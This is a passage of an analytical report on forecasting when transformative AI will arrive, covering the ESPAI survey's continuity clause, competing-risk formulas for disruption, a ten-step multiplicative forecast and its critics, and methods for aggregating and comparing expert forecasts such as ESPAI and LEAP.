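The clause is right above the answer boxes, so ESPAI respondents can hardly miss it, but it may not change their answers. People who don't see the clause may also ignore disruption, because a question about when machines will be able to drive trucks doesn't readily bring nuclear war to mind. In either case, removing the clause would make no difference to the results.

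The long gap between the dates for HLMI and FAOL doesn't show how much effect the clause has, because the two questions also differed in other ways. The 2016 results suggest that the clause explains little of the gap. Respondents who answered the questions about jobs did not see the clause, yet their median probability that machines could do a truck driver's job within 20 years was 75%. That leaves at most 25% for everything that might prevent it, including the collapse of civilisation. Over the same 20 years, the median probability was 0.01% for FAOL and 10% for HLMI. Fear of disruption can't explain a difference that large among people who were so optimistic about automating truck driving.

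AI Impacts may already have more direct evidence. The 2022 questionnaire has one box for comments on how respondents interpreted the HLMI question and another for the considerations that affected their answers, with similar boxes after the questions about jobs. The organisers could count how often each group mentioned war, pandemics or regulation in these comments. Before the next round, they could ask their test respondents what they would count as a major negative disruption.

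An experiment would give a better answer. ESPAI already assigns variants of some questions at random, including three versions of its question about human extinction. The organisers could do the same with three versions of the HLMI question and three of the FAOL question. One would include the clause and one would omit it. Another would tell respondents to count every future, including those in which war, disease or political decisions stop AI research. Everything else would have to stay the same within each set. The possible results would mean different things:

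- If people who see no clause answer like those who see it, and only the instruction to count every future makes forecasts later, then people ignore disruption unless someone reminds them of it. The clause would be nearly redundant, and the existing FAOL forecasts would in practice be conditional too.
- If people who see no clause answer like those told to count every future, and both groups give later dates than people who see the clause, then respondents do follow it. Leaving it out would change what the forecast means.
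- If all three groups give the same answers, people may be ignoring the instructions, or they may think disruption is too unlikely to matter. Asking everyone afterwards for the probability of a major disruption would help to distinguish these explanations.

Forecasts vary so much from person to person that a small difference between versions of the question would be hard to detect. About half of the people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 gave probabilities for fixed dates, and dividing them into three groups would give about 290 people per version. Given the spread of their answers for HLMI within 20 years, groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more. Someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, and a major disruption a 10% chance, should change her answer by at most three points between versions.

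The organisers could make the effect easier to detect by asking about a later date, which allows more time for disruption. They could also ask each respondent the question with and without the clause and compare the two answers. This would remove most of the variation between people, but it would also draw attention to the clause. The result would show how respondents apply the clause once they have noticed it, but not how many notice it in an ordinary survey.

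## How is a conditional probability converted into an unconditional one?

A planner with a forecast made under the continuity clause still needs the probability for the actual world, where a disruption may come first. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who could die of more than one cause. Someone who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer, so heart disease reduces the number of cancer deaths without making the cancer less dangerous. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call an event that rules out the one under study a competing event. The net risk of dying of prostate cancer is the risk if doctors had eliminated every other cause of death, and the crude risk is the risk with those causes still present. For AI, the net risk corresponds to the net probability,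 which assumes that disruption can't happen, and the crude risk corresponds to the unconditional probability.

The two can differ greatly. In *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, Hinchliffe and Lambert (2013) analyse the records of 38,544 women with breast cancer. Women diagnosed at 80 or older died of breast cancer at about twice the rate of women diagnosed before 60, but of heart disease at about 70 times the rate. A net probability would therefore overstate an older woman's chance of dying of breast cancer. Hinchliffe and Lambert consider net figures of little use to patients making decisions.

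### The formula for constant hazards

Suppose that a disruption, if it comes, ends AI research for good. Let a be the hazard of transformative AI and d the hazard of disruption, both constant and independent of each other. These are continuous rates, but for small values they are almost the same as yearly chances (a rate of 2% gives a 1.98% chance in a year). The net probability of AI by time t is

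1 − e^(−at).

For the unconditional probability, AI has to arrive while neither event has yet happened. The chance that neither has happened after u years is e^(−(a+d)u), and AI then arrives in the next short interval du with probability a × du. Adding up these chances from now until t gives

a/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−(a+d)t)).

The part in brackets is the probability that AI or a disruption has come by time t, and the fraction is the share of those cases in which AI came first. Hinchliffe and Lambert use a general version in which the hazards can change over time.

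Starting at the end of 2026, t is 4 for the end of 2030 and 54 for the end of 2080. With a at 2% a year, the results are:

| | By end of 2030 | By end of 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Net probability | 7.7% | 66% |
| Unconditional, d = 0.2% a year | 7.7% | 63% |
| Unconditional, d = 1% a year | 7.5% | 53% |

The clause hardly matters for 2030. At 1% a year, the chance of a disruption within four years is about 4%, and in most of those cases transformative AI wouldn't have arrived by 2030 anyway. A 30% conditional probability for 2030 becomes 29% unconditionally. The clause matters more for 2080, because the chance of a disruption by then is 42%, and in most of those cases AI would otherwise have arrived by 2080.

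It is tempting to take the net 66% and multiply it by the 58% chance of no disruption, but that gives 38% instead of 53%. Multiplying wrongly throws out futures in which AI arrives in 2040 and the disruption comes in 2060. A planner who has a net probability p for AI and a probability q for disruption over the same period can use

ln(1−p) / [ln(1−p) + ln(1−q)] × [1 − (1−p)(1−q)].

With p at 66% and q at 42%, this gives 53%. q has to be the chance of disruption if AI couldn't come first and prevent it.

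An unconditional curve also never reaches 100%, because in some futures the disruption comes first. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* makes the same point about deaths from a single cause. In our example, the curve's upper limit is a/(a+d), which is 67% when d is 1%. If disruption were at least as likely as AI in every year, the curve would never reach 50%, so the unconditional forecast would have no median year, even if the forecaster were certain that AI is possible.

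### Converting a forecast whose hazard changes

Real forecasts rarely have a constant hazard. To convert one, a planner multiplies the original forecast's probability for each year by the chance that no disruption has come by then, and adds up the results. Suppose the engineer interviewed earlier was following the clause when she settled on 6% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2080.

| | Her forecast | Unconditional, d = 0.2% | Unconditional, d = 1% |
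|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2030 | 6% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| By end of 2045 | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| By end of 2080 | 75% | 72% | 63% |

At 1% a year, her median year moves from 2045 to about 2051. This shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between answers to the two forms of the HLMI question in 2023, so the clause is not the largest source of error for a planner using survey results.

The calculations so far treat every disruption as permanent, which is too pessimistic for most wars and pandemics. If each disruption in the constant-hazard example stopped AI research for ten years and then let it resume, the probability by 2080 would be about 63% instead of 53%. A ten-year stoppage would lower the probability by 2030 as much as a permanent one. The right value of d therefore depends on the date. For 2030 it should include anything that would stop progress for a few years, and for 2080 mainly disasters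 from which research would take decades to recover.

### What does "no disruption" rule out?

A respondent can reasonably read the clause in several ways, including as a request for the net probability. The table uses the same hazards as before, 2% for AI and 1% for disruption, and assumes that disruptions can still happen after AI arrives.

| What the forecaster assumes | By end of 2030 | By end of 2080 |
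|---|---|---|
| Disruption can't happen | 7.7% | 66% |
| No disruption happens before the date | 7.7% | 66% |
| No disruption happens before AI arrives or the date comes | 7.8% | 73% |
| AI arrives at some point, before any disruption | 11% | 80% |

We can derive the 73% by counting outcomes in 100 possible futures. If disruption couldn't happen, AI would arrive by 2080 in 66 of them and not in the other 34. Once disruptions are possible, one comes before AI in 13 of the 66, which leaves 53, and before 2080 in 14 of the 34, which leaves 20. AI therefore arrives in 53 of the 73 remaining futures, or 73%.

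The figure exceeds 66% because this condition is easier to meet in futures where AI comes early. Civilisation has to avoid disruption for only nine years if AI arrives in 2035, but for 54 years if AI hasn't arrived by 2080. The condition therefore removes about a fifth of the futures with AI and more than two-fifths of those without it. If the condition were instead that no disruption happens before 2080, whether or not AI has arrived, it would remove the same share of both groups and leave the probability at 66%.

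The last row assumes that AI does arrive, as LEAP's median year also does, so the result can have little to do with how hard AI is to build. Someone who gives AI a hazard of only 0.1% a year has a net probability of about 5% by 2080. If disruption has a hazard of 1% a year, the same person would have to answer 45% on this reading, because AI that arrives before a disruption has to arrive fairly soon.

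This affects the survey wording proposed earlier, which asks respondents to assume that nothing stops AI research before HLMI exists. A respondent who imagines a world safe from disruption would say 66%, while one who assumes HLMI will exist would say 80%. The organisers could avoid this ambiguity by asking people to imagine that disruption is impossible and adding that HLMI may still never arrive.

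### When AI and disruption are connected

All these formulas assume that the two hazards are independent. Hinchliffe and Lambert warn that when competing causes are dependent, the usual calculation of a net probability no longer gives a result that can be interpreted as a probability. Independence is also hard to check from data, because nobody can observe when cancer would have killed a patient who died of heart disease.

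One connection is that AI might cause the disruption. Suppose AI has a 2% hazard and is the only source of disruption, so that it arrives by 2080 in 66 of 100 futures. Suppose also that in 30% of those, or 20 futures, it ends civilisation by 2080. A forecaster who assumes that civilisation is intact in 2080 has to discard those 20, leaving 46 futures with AI and 34 without. Her probability for AI falls from 66% to about 58%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how hard it is to build. If AI ended civilisation in 10% of cases instead, her probability would be 64%.

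AI could also raise the risk of war before it is built. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, ask readers to imagine leading Russia while an American company is close to AGI. Russia could lose its export markets and military standing, and would have little time to react. Using weapons or cutting off trade to attack the companies or countries building AGI could then delay it by years. If so, treating d as independent understates how often disruption comes just before AI would have arrived.

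AI and disruption can also share a cause. Rivalry between great powers may lead governments to spend heavily on AI, and it also makes war more likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks the coming decades are equally likely to be tense or calm. If they are tense, the hazard is 3% a year for AI and 2% for disruption. If they are calm, the hazard is 1% for AI and zero for disruption. The averages are 2% for AI and 1% for disruption, the same hazards we have been using.

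| | AI by end of 2080 |
|---|---|
| Unconditional probability | 49% |
| She learns that no disruption happens by 2080 | 51% |
| Someone prevents all disruption, but the rivalry continues | 61% |
| Someone ends the rivalry | 42% |

If she learns that there is no disruption by 2080, her probability for a tense period drops from 50% to 25%, so she expects slower progress in AI. If somebody instead prevents disruption without affecting the rivalry, say through a very reliable system for avoiding accidental war, she learns nothing about which kind of period it is. AI companies keep the government money that the rivalry brings, and their work is never interrupted.

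Young and colleagues define the net risk by imagining an intervention that eliminates the competing event, which corresponds to the 61%. A respondent who reads "assuming that science continues" as information about the future would instead give 51%. The probability also depends on what prevents war. A treaty that ended the rivalry would also remove a reason to develop AI quickly, so the last figure in the table is lower than the unconditional one.

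The connection affects the conversion of a forecast less than that ten-point gap suggests. A planner who knew only the net 61% and the 33% chance of disruption by 2080, and wrongly assumed independence, would get an unconditional probability of 52%, which is three points too high. For 2030, the four figures, apart from the one for ending the rivalry, are all between 7% and 8%.

The same distinction helps with judging policies. Young and colleagues' main example is a trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer. If a treatment made patients more likely to die of heart disease, fewer would live long enough to die of the cancer, and the treatment could look effective against cancer when it wasn't. Similarly, a policy that made nuclear war more likely would lower the unconditional probability of transformative AI by 2080. A reader who saw only that number fall might conclude that AI had become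 harder to build. Publishing the net figure as well would help prevent this mistake.

### Estimates of the risk of disruption

A planner needs a value for d to use these formulas with real forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected estimates of war and pandemic risk while working on their own forecast. The table gives some of them, with the constant yearly hazard each implies. They come from Metaculus, a 2021 study of how often extreme epidemics occur, a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, and a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament figure is the median for about 30 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) on Sanders's team.

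| Event | Source and date | Estimate | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan by 2035 | Metaculus, May 2023 | 40% | about 4% |
| Great-power war by 2043 | Metaculus, October 2022 | 45% | about 3% |
| World War III by 2050 | Metaculus, May 2023 | 23% | about 1% |
| Pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu | Epidemic study, 2021 | 1% a year | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic kills over a billion people by 2100 | Catastrophic-risk survey, 2008 | 10% | 0.11% |
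| Nuclear war kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 | Tournament, October 2022 | 2% | 0.07% |
| Natural pandemic kills over a billion people by 2100 | Catastrophic-risk survey, 2008 | 5% | 0.06% |

These estimates are between three and eighteen years old, so a planner in 2026 should look for newer ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put little trust in Metaculus's estimate for world war because its forecasters have no money at stake. They prefer the 2% estimate from Sanders's team, but treat it as a lower bound, since a nuclear war could delay AI for years without killing a tenth of humanity.

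For 2080, the last three rows are probably the most useful, since disasters on that scale could plausibly stop AI research for decades. Together they add up to a little over 0.2% a year, close to the lower value of d in our examples. At that rate, the unconditional probability by 2080 is only about three percentage points below the net probability. The total leaves out disasters caused by AI itself, apart from its possible use in engineering a pandemic. It is too low for anyone who expects AI to make the world much more dangerous.

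An invasion of Taiwan is much more likely than any of these disasters, and it matters most for forecasts of near dates. Suppose an invasion would rule out transformative AI by 2030 and has a 4% chance of happening each year. The probability of transformative AI by 2030 then falls from 7.7% to 7.1%, a small change compared with the disagreements among forecasters.

### Less than 1% by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include disruption in their forecast from the start. They gave transformative AGI a 0.4% probability by 2043 in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges gave AGI roughly 10% to 45% by the same year. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have already deployed on a large scale, so it requires cheap robots as well as capable software.

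The paper lists ten things that have to happen for transformative AI to arrive, and estimates the probability of each, given that the ones before it have happened. Multiplying these ten conditional probabilities gives the unconditional probability that all ten happen. The paper later repeats the exercise for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
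| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems don't themselves cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
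| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All ten together | 0.4% | 41% |

The figures for war, pandemics and depression are the chances that these events don't delay AGI beyond the date, which are higher than the chances that they don't happen at all. For war, the authors began with six superforecasters who in 2021 gave a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which becomes 36% over fifteen years. They also considered Metaculus forecasts of world war, then raised their estimate because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely. They settled on a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI beyond the date. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war causes such a delay.

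They put the chance of derailment at 5% for a natural pandemic and another 5% for an engineered one. To get the depression figure, they counted the Great Depression as the only slump in about 200 years that slowed American technology, which suggests a 10% chance of another within 20 years. They guessed that half of such slumps would delay AGI past 2043.

Most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps. The last five steps, which cover derailment, multiply to 38%, so leaving them out would raise the 2043 forecast to only 1.1%. For 2100, they multiply to 72%, and leaving them out would raise the forecast from 41% to 57%.

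Derailment therefore cuts the near forecast proportionally more than the far one. In our formula, disruption hardly affected the near forecast, because the formula spreads AI's arrival over the whole period and AI often comes before the disruption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that if AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably be in the last five years, so almost any earlier war would come before AGI, and even a few years' delay would miss the deadline. A forecast for 2100 leaves time to recover, so only a lasting collapse would matter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should use much lower chances of derailment.

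### Objections to multiplying ten steps

Dividing an event into enough steps can make it look unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this danger and give the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by treating it as six stages with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, and should have a better than even chance in the sixth.

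The authors reply that their estimates do account for earlier successes. They expect companies in a world close to AGI to build chip factories and power stations far faster than they do today, and would otherwise have given production a much lower probability than 46%. They also cite their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that the method can produce high probabilities. That estimate shows that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps doesn't always give a tiny number, but not that the figures for 2043 are right.

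Critics also object that the steps aren't separate. Better algorithms reduce the computing that AGI needs, which makes it cheaper to run and reduces the number of chips required, so a great success in one step can make up for a shortfall in another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for part of this by averaging over seven equally likely cases for how many silicon wafers AGI needs. They give a 98% chance of making enough chips and power if it needs fewer than 100,000 wafers, and less than 1% if it needs more than a billion. Someone who thinks that a running cost under $25 an hour rules out the three largest cases would get 79% for this step instead of 46%. That would raise the final answer only from 0.4% to 0.7%, so the objection has to apply to several steps to change the conclusion.

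A similar objection concerns Taiwan. The high probability given to derailment by war assumes that most advanced chips still come from there. But an earlier step assumes that chip production has grown enormously, probably with many new factories elsewhere, which would make an invasion less damaging. The authors conceded that they might have relied too heavily on where factories are today.

The objection that could change the result most is that the list includes events that slow AI down but none that speed it up. An arms race might bring in huge sums of government money, or an early, expensive AGI might discover how to build a cheap one. Suppose three such events each have a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2043 when it would not otherwise have arrived by then. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which raises the forecast from 0.4% to more than 14%. If each has a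 1% chance, the forecast is still about 3%.

The authors replied that they hadn't explicitly given any probability to such events and that it was reasonable to do so. However, 5% may be too high. An arms race that saved five years wouldn't help if the technical steps would otherwise be finished decades after 2043, whereas a five-year delay would be enough to miss the date if they were only just on schedule. Whether 1% or 5% is closer depends mainly on how much an early AGI could speed up the remaining work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that it could do much, because steam engines, electricity and computers also helped to build their own successors and still took decades to transform the economy.

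## How are many forecasts combined into one?

The contest judges' probabilities for 2043 were at least 25 times as high as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. When forecasts differ this much, a planner's combined forecast depends a good deal on the method she picks. ESPAI's organisers, who have thousands of answers to combine, first turn each respondent's answers into a full curve and then average the curves.

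### From three points to a curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers can't average these pairs directly, because some respondents are given years and asked for probabilities, while others are given probabilities and asked for years. Instead, they fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs. The curve gives a probability for every year, so the organisers can average the respondents' probabilities year by year.

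Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. The chance that the event happens around t years after the survey is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ).

The number k sets the shape of the curve. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and rises over time if k is larger. The number θ stretches or compresses the curve along the time axis. A computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the respondent's three points.

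A curve with two adjustable numbers can generally pass through two points, but it will pass through a third only by chance. Someone who gave the median answers for HLMI in 2023 would put a 10%, 50% and 90% chance at 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k at 1.5 and θ at 17 years nearly matches all three points, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. But for someone who gave the median answers for FAOL (40, 70 and 100 years), a gamma curve that matches the first two points gives 83% at 100 years instead of 90%.

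Adamczewski objects more to how the organisers measure closeness than to these small misses. They use squared error: they square the gap between the stated and fitted probability at each point and choose the curve with the smallest total. This treats a gap of ten percentage points the same anywhere on the scale, which is how, in his example, a stated 90% chance of the event within 150 years became a fitted 99.98%. The fit reduced the chance that it would take longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

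He recommends log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, this is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

Log loss is smallest when the fitted probability q equals the stated probability p, and it grows quickly when q gets close to 0 or 1 and p doesn't. Fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% adds about 26 times as much log loss as fitting 60% to a stated 50%, although the squared errors are nearly equal. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve couldn't match all three points, minimizing squared error often produced a curve that matched two and completely missed the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

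Yet the combined forecast hardly moved when he refitted the curves with log loss. It also changed very little when he tried other families of curves, including one he designed to pass through all three points exactly. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though he points out that most of the original fits were acceptable. Arithmetic may explain much of the rest. An error that turns 90% into 99.98% changes the odds enormously but moves that person's probability by only ten points. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in some year, and none were too low, the average would be 1.5 points too high.

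In 2023, the respondents who gave probabilities did so for HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or by 2033, 2043 and 2063. Both 2030 and 2080 fall outside that range, so these respondents' forecasts for those years come entirely from the fitted curves. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so if someone gave 50% for 2063 because she thinks HLMI may never come, her curve will keep rising anyway. The other families Adamczewski tried share this property, so his comparison can't measure how much it affects the forecasts.

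### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose three forecasters give transformative AI a 1%, 10% and 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. There are three common ways to combine their answers.

- The mean of probabilities is (1 + 10 + 60)/3, or about 24%.
- The median is the middle answer, 10%.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.119. Converting back, 0.119/1.119 is about 11%.

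The table shows what happens when one of the three changes her answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 37% | 10% | 32% |
| 0%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| 1%, 10%, 100% | 37% | 10% | 100% |

The mean is the right answer for a planner who thinks one of the three forecasters is correct and doesn't know which. But a single forecaster contributes 20 of its 24 percentage points, and the mean barely changes when the most sceptical forecaster lowers her probability from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold drop.

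With the geometric mean of odds, that change halves the result. This makes sense if she has strong evidence for 0.1%, but not if she is overconfident or has picked a small number to mean "very unlikely". Adamczewski therefore thinks we should use this method only when we can take extreme answers at face value. That condition is hard for a survey to meet, because people's estimates of small probabilities can change enormously with the answer scale.

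The median depends only on the order of the answers, so one absurd answer can't change it much. But it also discards useful information. If the forecaster at 60% learned something that justified 99%, the median would still be 10%.

For a far date, the mean is often too low instead. If the same three people gave 25%, 80% and 99% for 2080, the mean would be 68%, the median 80% and the geometric mean of odds 84%. A few answers far from the rest pull the mean toward them, whether they are high or low.

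A single answer of 0% or 100% sets the geometric mean of odds to that value, regardless of the other answers, unless the group contains both, in which case the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, and many more have fitted curves that come too close to those values for a computer to distinguish, so Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the survey as it stood.

One remedy is to set limits, for example by counting every answer below 1% as 1% and every answer above 99% as 99%. But the limits can determine the result. In the fourth row of the table, counting the 0% as 1% gives 11%, while counting it as 0.1% gives 5%. When Adamczewski tried various limits on the survey data, the result came close to the ordinary mean only with limits of about 10% and 90%. So using the mean is a little like counting every answer beyond those limits as 10% or 90%, which seems odd in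 a survey that asks when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

One can also average the years people name instead of their probabilities, but a few enormous answers then dominate the mean. In 2023 the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still had this problem in their 2018 survey after discarding all answers above 5,000 years. For a broadly capable AI system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, the mean wait for a 50% chance was 106 years and the median was 50. They also combined the respondents' curves with a median method and got 56 years.

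The median avoids the choice between averaging years and averaging probabilities. Taking the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year gives the same curve as taking the median of their years for each probability. For example, the median curve reaches 20% in the year by which half the respondents' curves have reached 20%. Adamczewski prefers the median only because it avoids this choice, and has very little confidence that it improves on the mean.

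### The 2023 survey reanalysed

Unlike the published forecast, Adamczewski's preferred one uses the median instead of the mean and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast of when machines could do all human work. More people answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight.

The table compares the results. The values in the row for pooling with the mean and in the columns for 2030 and 2080 are estimates that assume a constant hazard between the published points.

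| Forecast | Reaches 20% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 80% | By end of 2030 | By end of 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 18% | 69% |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 5% | 37% |
| Pooled, mean | about 2036 | about 2075 | after 2110 | 11% | 53% |
| Pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 6% | 60% |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the median year of FAOL, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

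Almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling HLMI and FAOL. Averaging their mean curves gives about 2075, and replacing the mean with the median changes that date by only a couple of years. Adamczewski also notes that, for HLMI and FAOL separately, his method gives nearly the same median year as the original method.

Using the median instead of the mean has much more effect at the two ends of the curve. Pooling alone delays the 20% point by about five years, and the median delays it by roughly another twelve. Pooling alone would push the 80% point beyond 2110, since the two mean curves average only 65% in that year, but the median brings it forward to 2103.

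The same pattern appears in all six questions Adamczewski examined, on HLMI, FAOL and four single occupations. The median curve starts below the mean curve, later overtakes it, and concentrates the probability in fewer years. The FAOL answers show why. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents give very low probabilities, and a minority give high ones that raise the mean. For 2080 and 2100, one large group answers near 0% and another near 100%. By 2500, most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived, but the remaining doubters hold the mean down, so it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

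A reader who wants a probability for 2030 therefore needs to know how the survey's answers were combined. In the table, using the median instead of the mean lowers the pooled figure for 2030 from 11% to 6%, and the true median is probably lower still, because most people's curves rise slowly at first. For 2080, the same change raises the figure.

### Should HLMI and FAOL share a curve?

The main argument for pooling is that the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) describe nearly the same event, so the long gap between their dates comes mostly from wording. The organisers already accept this reasoning when they combine the two forms of each question, which also produce very different dates. Leaving out the FAOL answers also makes the forecast earlier than using all the answers would. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*,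 Grace (2022) acknowledged this about that year's HLMI forecast, which she described as "biasedly" excluding the FAOL answers.

Publishing two separate dates hasn't led readers to use both. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only HLMI, the earlier date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it supports his worry that most people will remember a single date, usually the earlier one.

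The other differences between the questions, especially the continuity clause, are reasons against pooling. If HLMI respondents followed the clause, a pooled curve mixes their conditional forecasts with unconditional ones, and nobody can convert the result into either kind. If many people misread FAOL as a question about adoption, pooling also adds their mistake to the forecast.

The equal weights are also hard to justify. Each question gets half the weight only because the organisers wrote two, and a third question about human-level AI would have changed that. The HLMI question had more than twice as many respondents as the other. Weighting the questions by number of respondents would move the pooled median year under the mean method twelve years earlier, to about 2063.

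AI Impacts published Adamczewski's report and recommended it to readers in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. But Portfolio still gives separate dates from the latest round. Giving both dates is better when there is room, because readers can pool them later but can't recover them from a pooled date without the original answers. When there is room for only one, the pooled date is less misleading than the HLMI date alone.

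### How sure is the average, and how far apart are the people?

The published HLMI and FAOL curves each have a narrow band around them, which marks a 95% confidence interval for the mean. The organisers calculate it by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and work out its mean curve. They repeat this many times and mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the mean curves. The band shows how much the average might have differed if other researchers from the same population had happened to reply.

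The confidence interval for the mean gets narrower as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. Suppose individual probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The interval then extends about 6 points either side of the mean with 100 respondents, and about 1.4 points with 1,700. ESPAI's interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this came from the larger sample, not from closer agreement among respondents.

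To show the spread of opinion, Adamczewski replaced the confidence interval with a band containing the middle half of the individual curves. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, where the median is 20%, the band runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. For automation by 2103, the band runs from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski chose the middle half because a band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole graph.

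Some of this spread comes from pooling answers to different questions, but people also disagree widely about the same question. Among respondents asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 90%.

A combined probability also doesn't show whether forecasters are unsure or disagree with each other. The mean is 50% if everyone in a group gives 50%, but also if half the group gives 0% and the other half 100%, even though nobody in the second group has any doubt. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the LEAP questions, about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

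On one of those questions, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous math problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

AI researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In 2023, ESPAI asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Grace and colleagues report that 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount", and 10% said "a lot".

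## What do forecasters say now, and how can their numbers be compared?

Forecasters in late 2026 give dates of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2098 for full automation of labour (FAOL) and 2050 for AGI, while one company leader says "two to three years". To compare these forecasts, a reader has to convert each into a probability of arrival by the end of 2030 and by the end of 2080, as seen from the end of 2026. Some of these conversions are sound, but others are little better than guesses.

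### LEAP's survey, worked in full

LEAP's forecasts are the easiest to compare because its experts gave several points on a probability curve. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system has to be on sale, but it needs to beat the 90th-percentile professional on only 90% of an occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, a much looser limit than ESPAI's.

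The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. The dates are conditional on that happening, so to get the overall probability of agreement by a given year, we have to multiply the conditional probability by 0.8.

| By end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

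The overall curve therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if the hazard is constant between those years. That is about seven years later than the Institute's headline year of 2050.

The year 2030 comes before the first point on the curve, so we know only that the probability by then is at most 20%. If the hazard is constant from the survey to 2039, it is 1.6% a year, which gives a probability of about 7% by the end of 2030. This is probably a little high, since most people's curves rise slowly at first. The year 2080 falls between the last two points, so the probability by then is between 60% and 80%, and assuming a constant hazard between those points puts it at about 70%.

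Multiplying the medians is only approximate, because the panelist with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100, and their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. If the conditional probabilities are 50%, 90% and 20% respectively, the panelists' overall probabilities for 2050 are 30%, 72% and 19%, with a median of 30%. Another pairing gives a median of 48%. The multiplication is exact if ranking the panelists by how sure they are that AGI will come gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That seems roughly plausible, and the Institute could check it by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

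The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. Assuming a constant hazard on either side of 2047, their chance is about 10% by 2030 and 70% by 2080. The 10% is a rougher estimate than the experts' 7% because it is based only on the figure for 2047, 21 years away. The same method would give the experts 9% by 2030 if their answer for 2039 were ignored.

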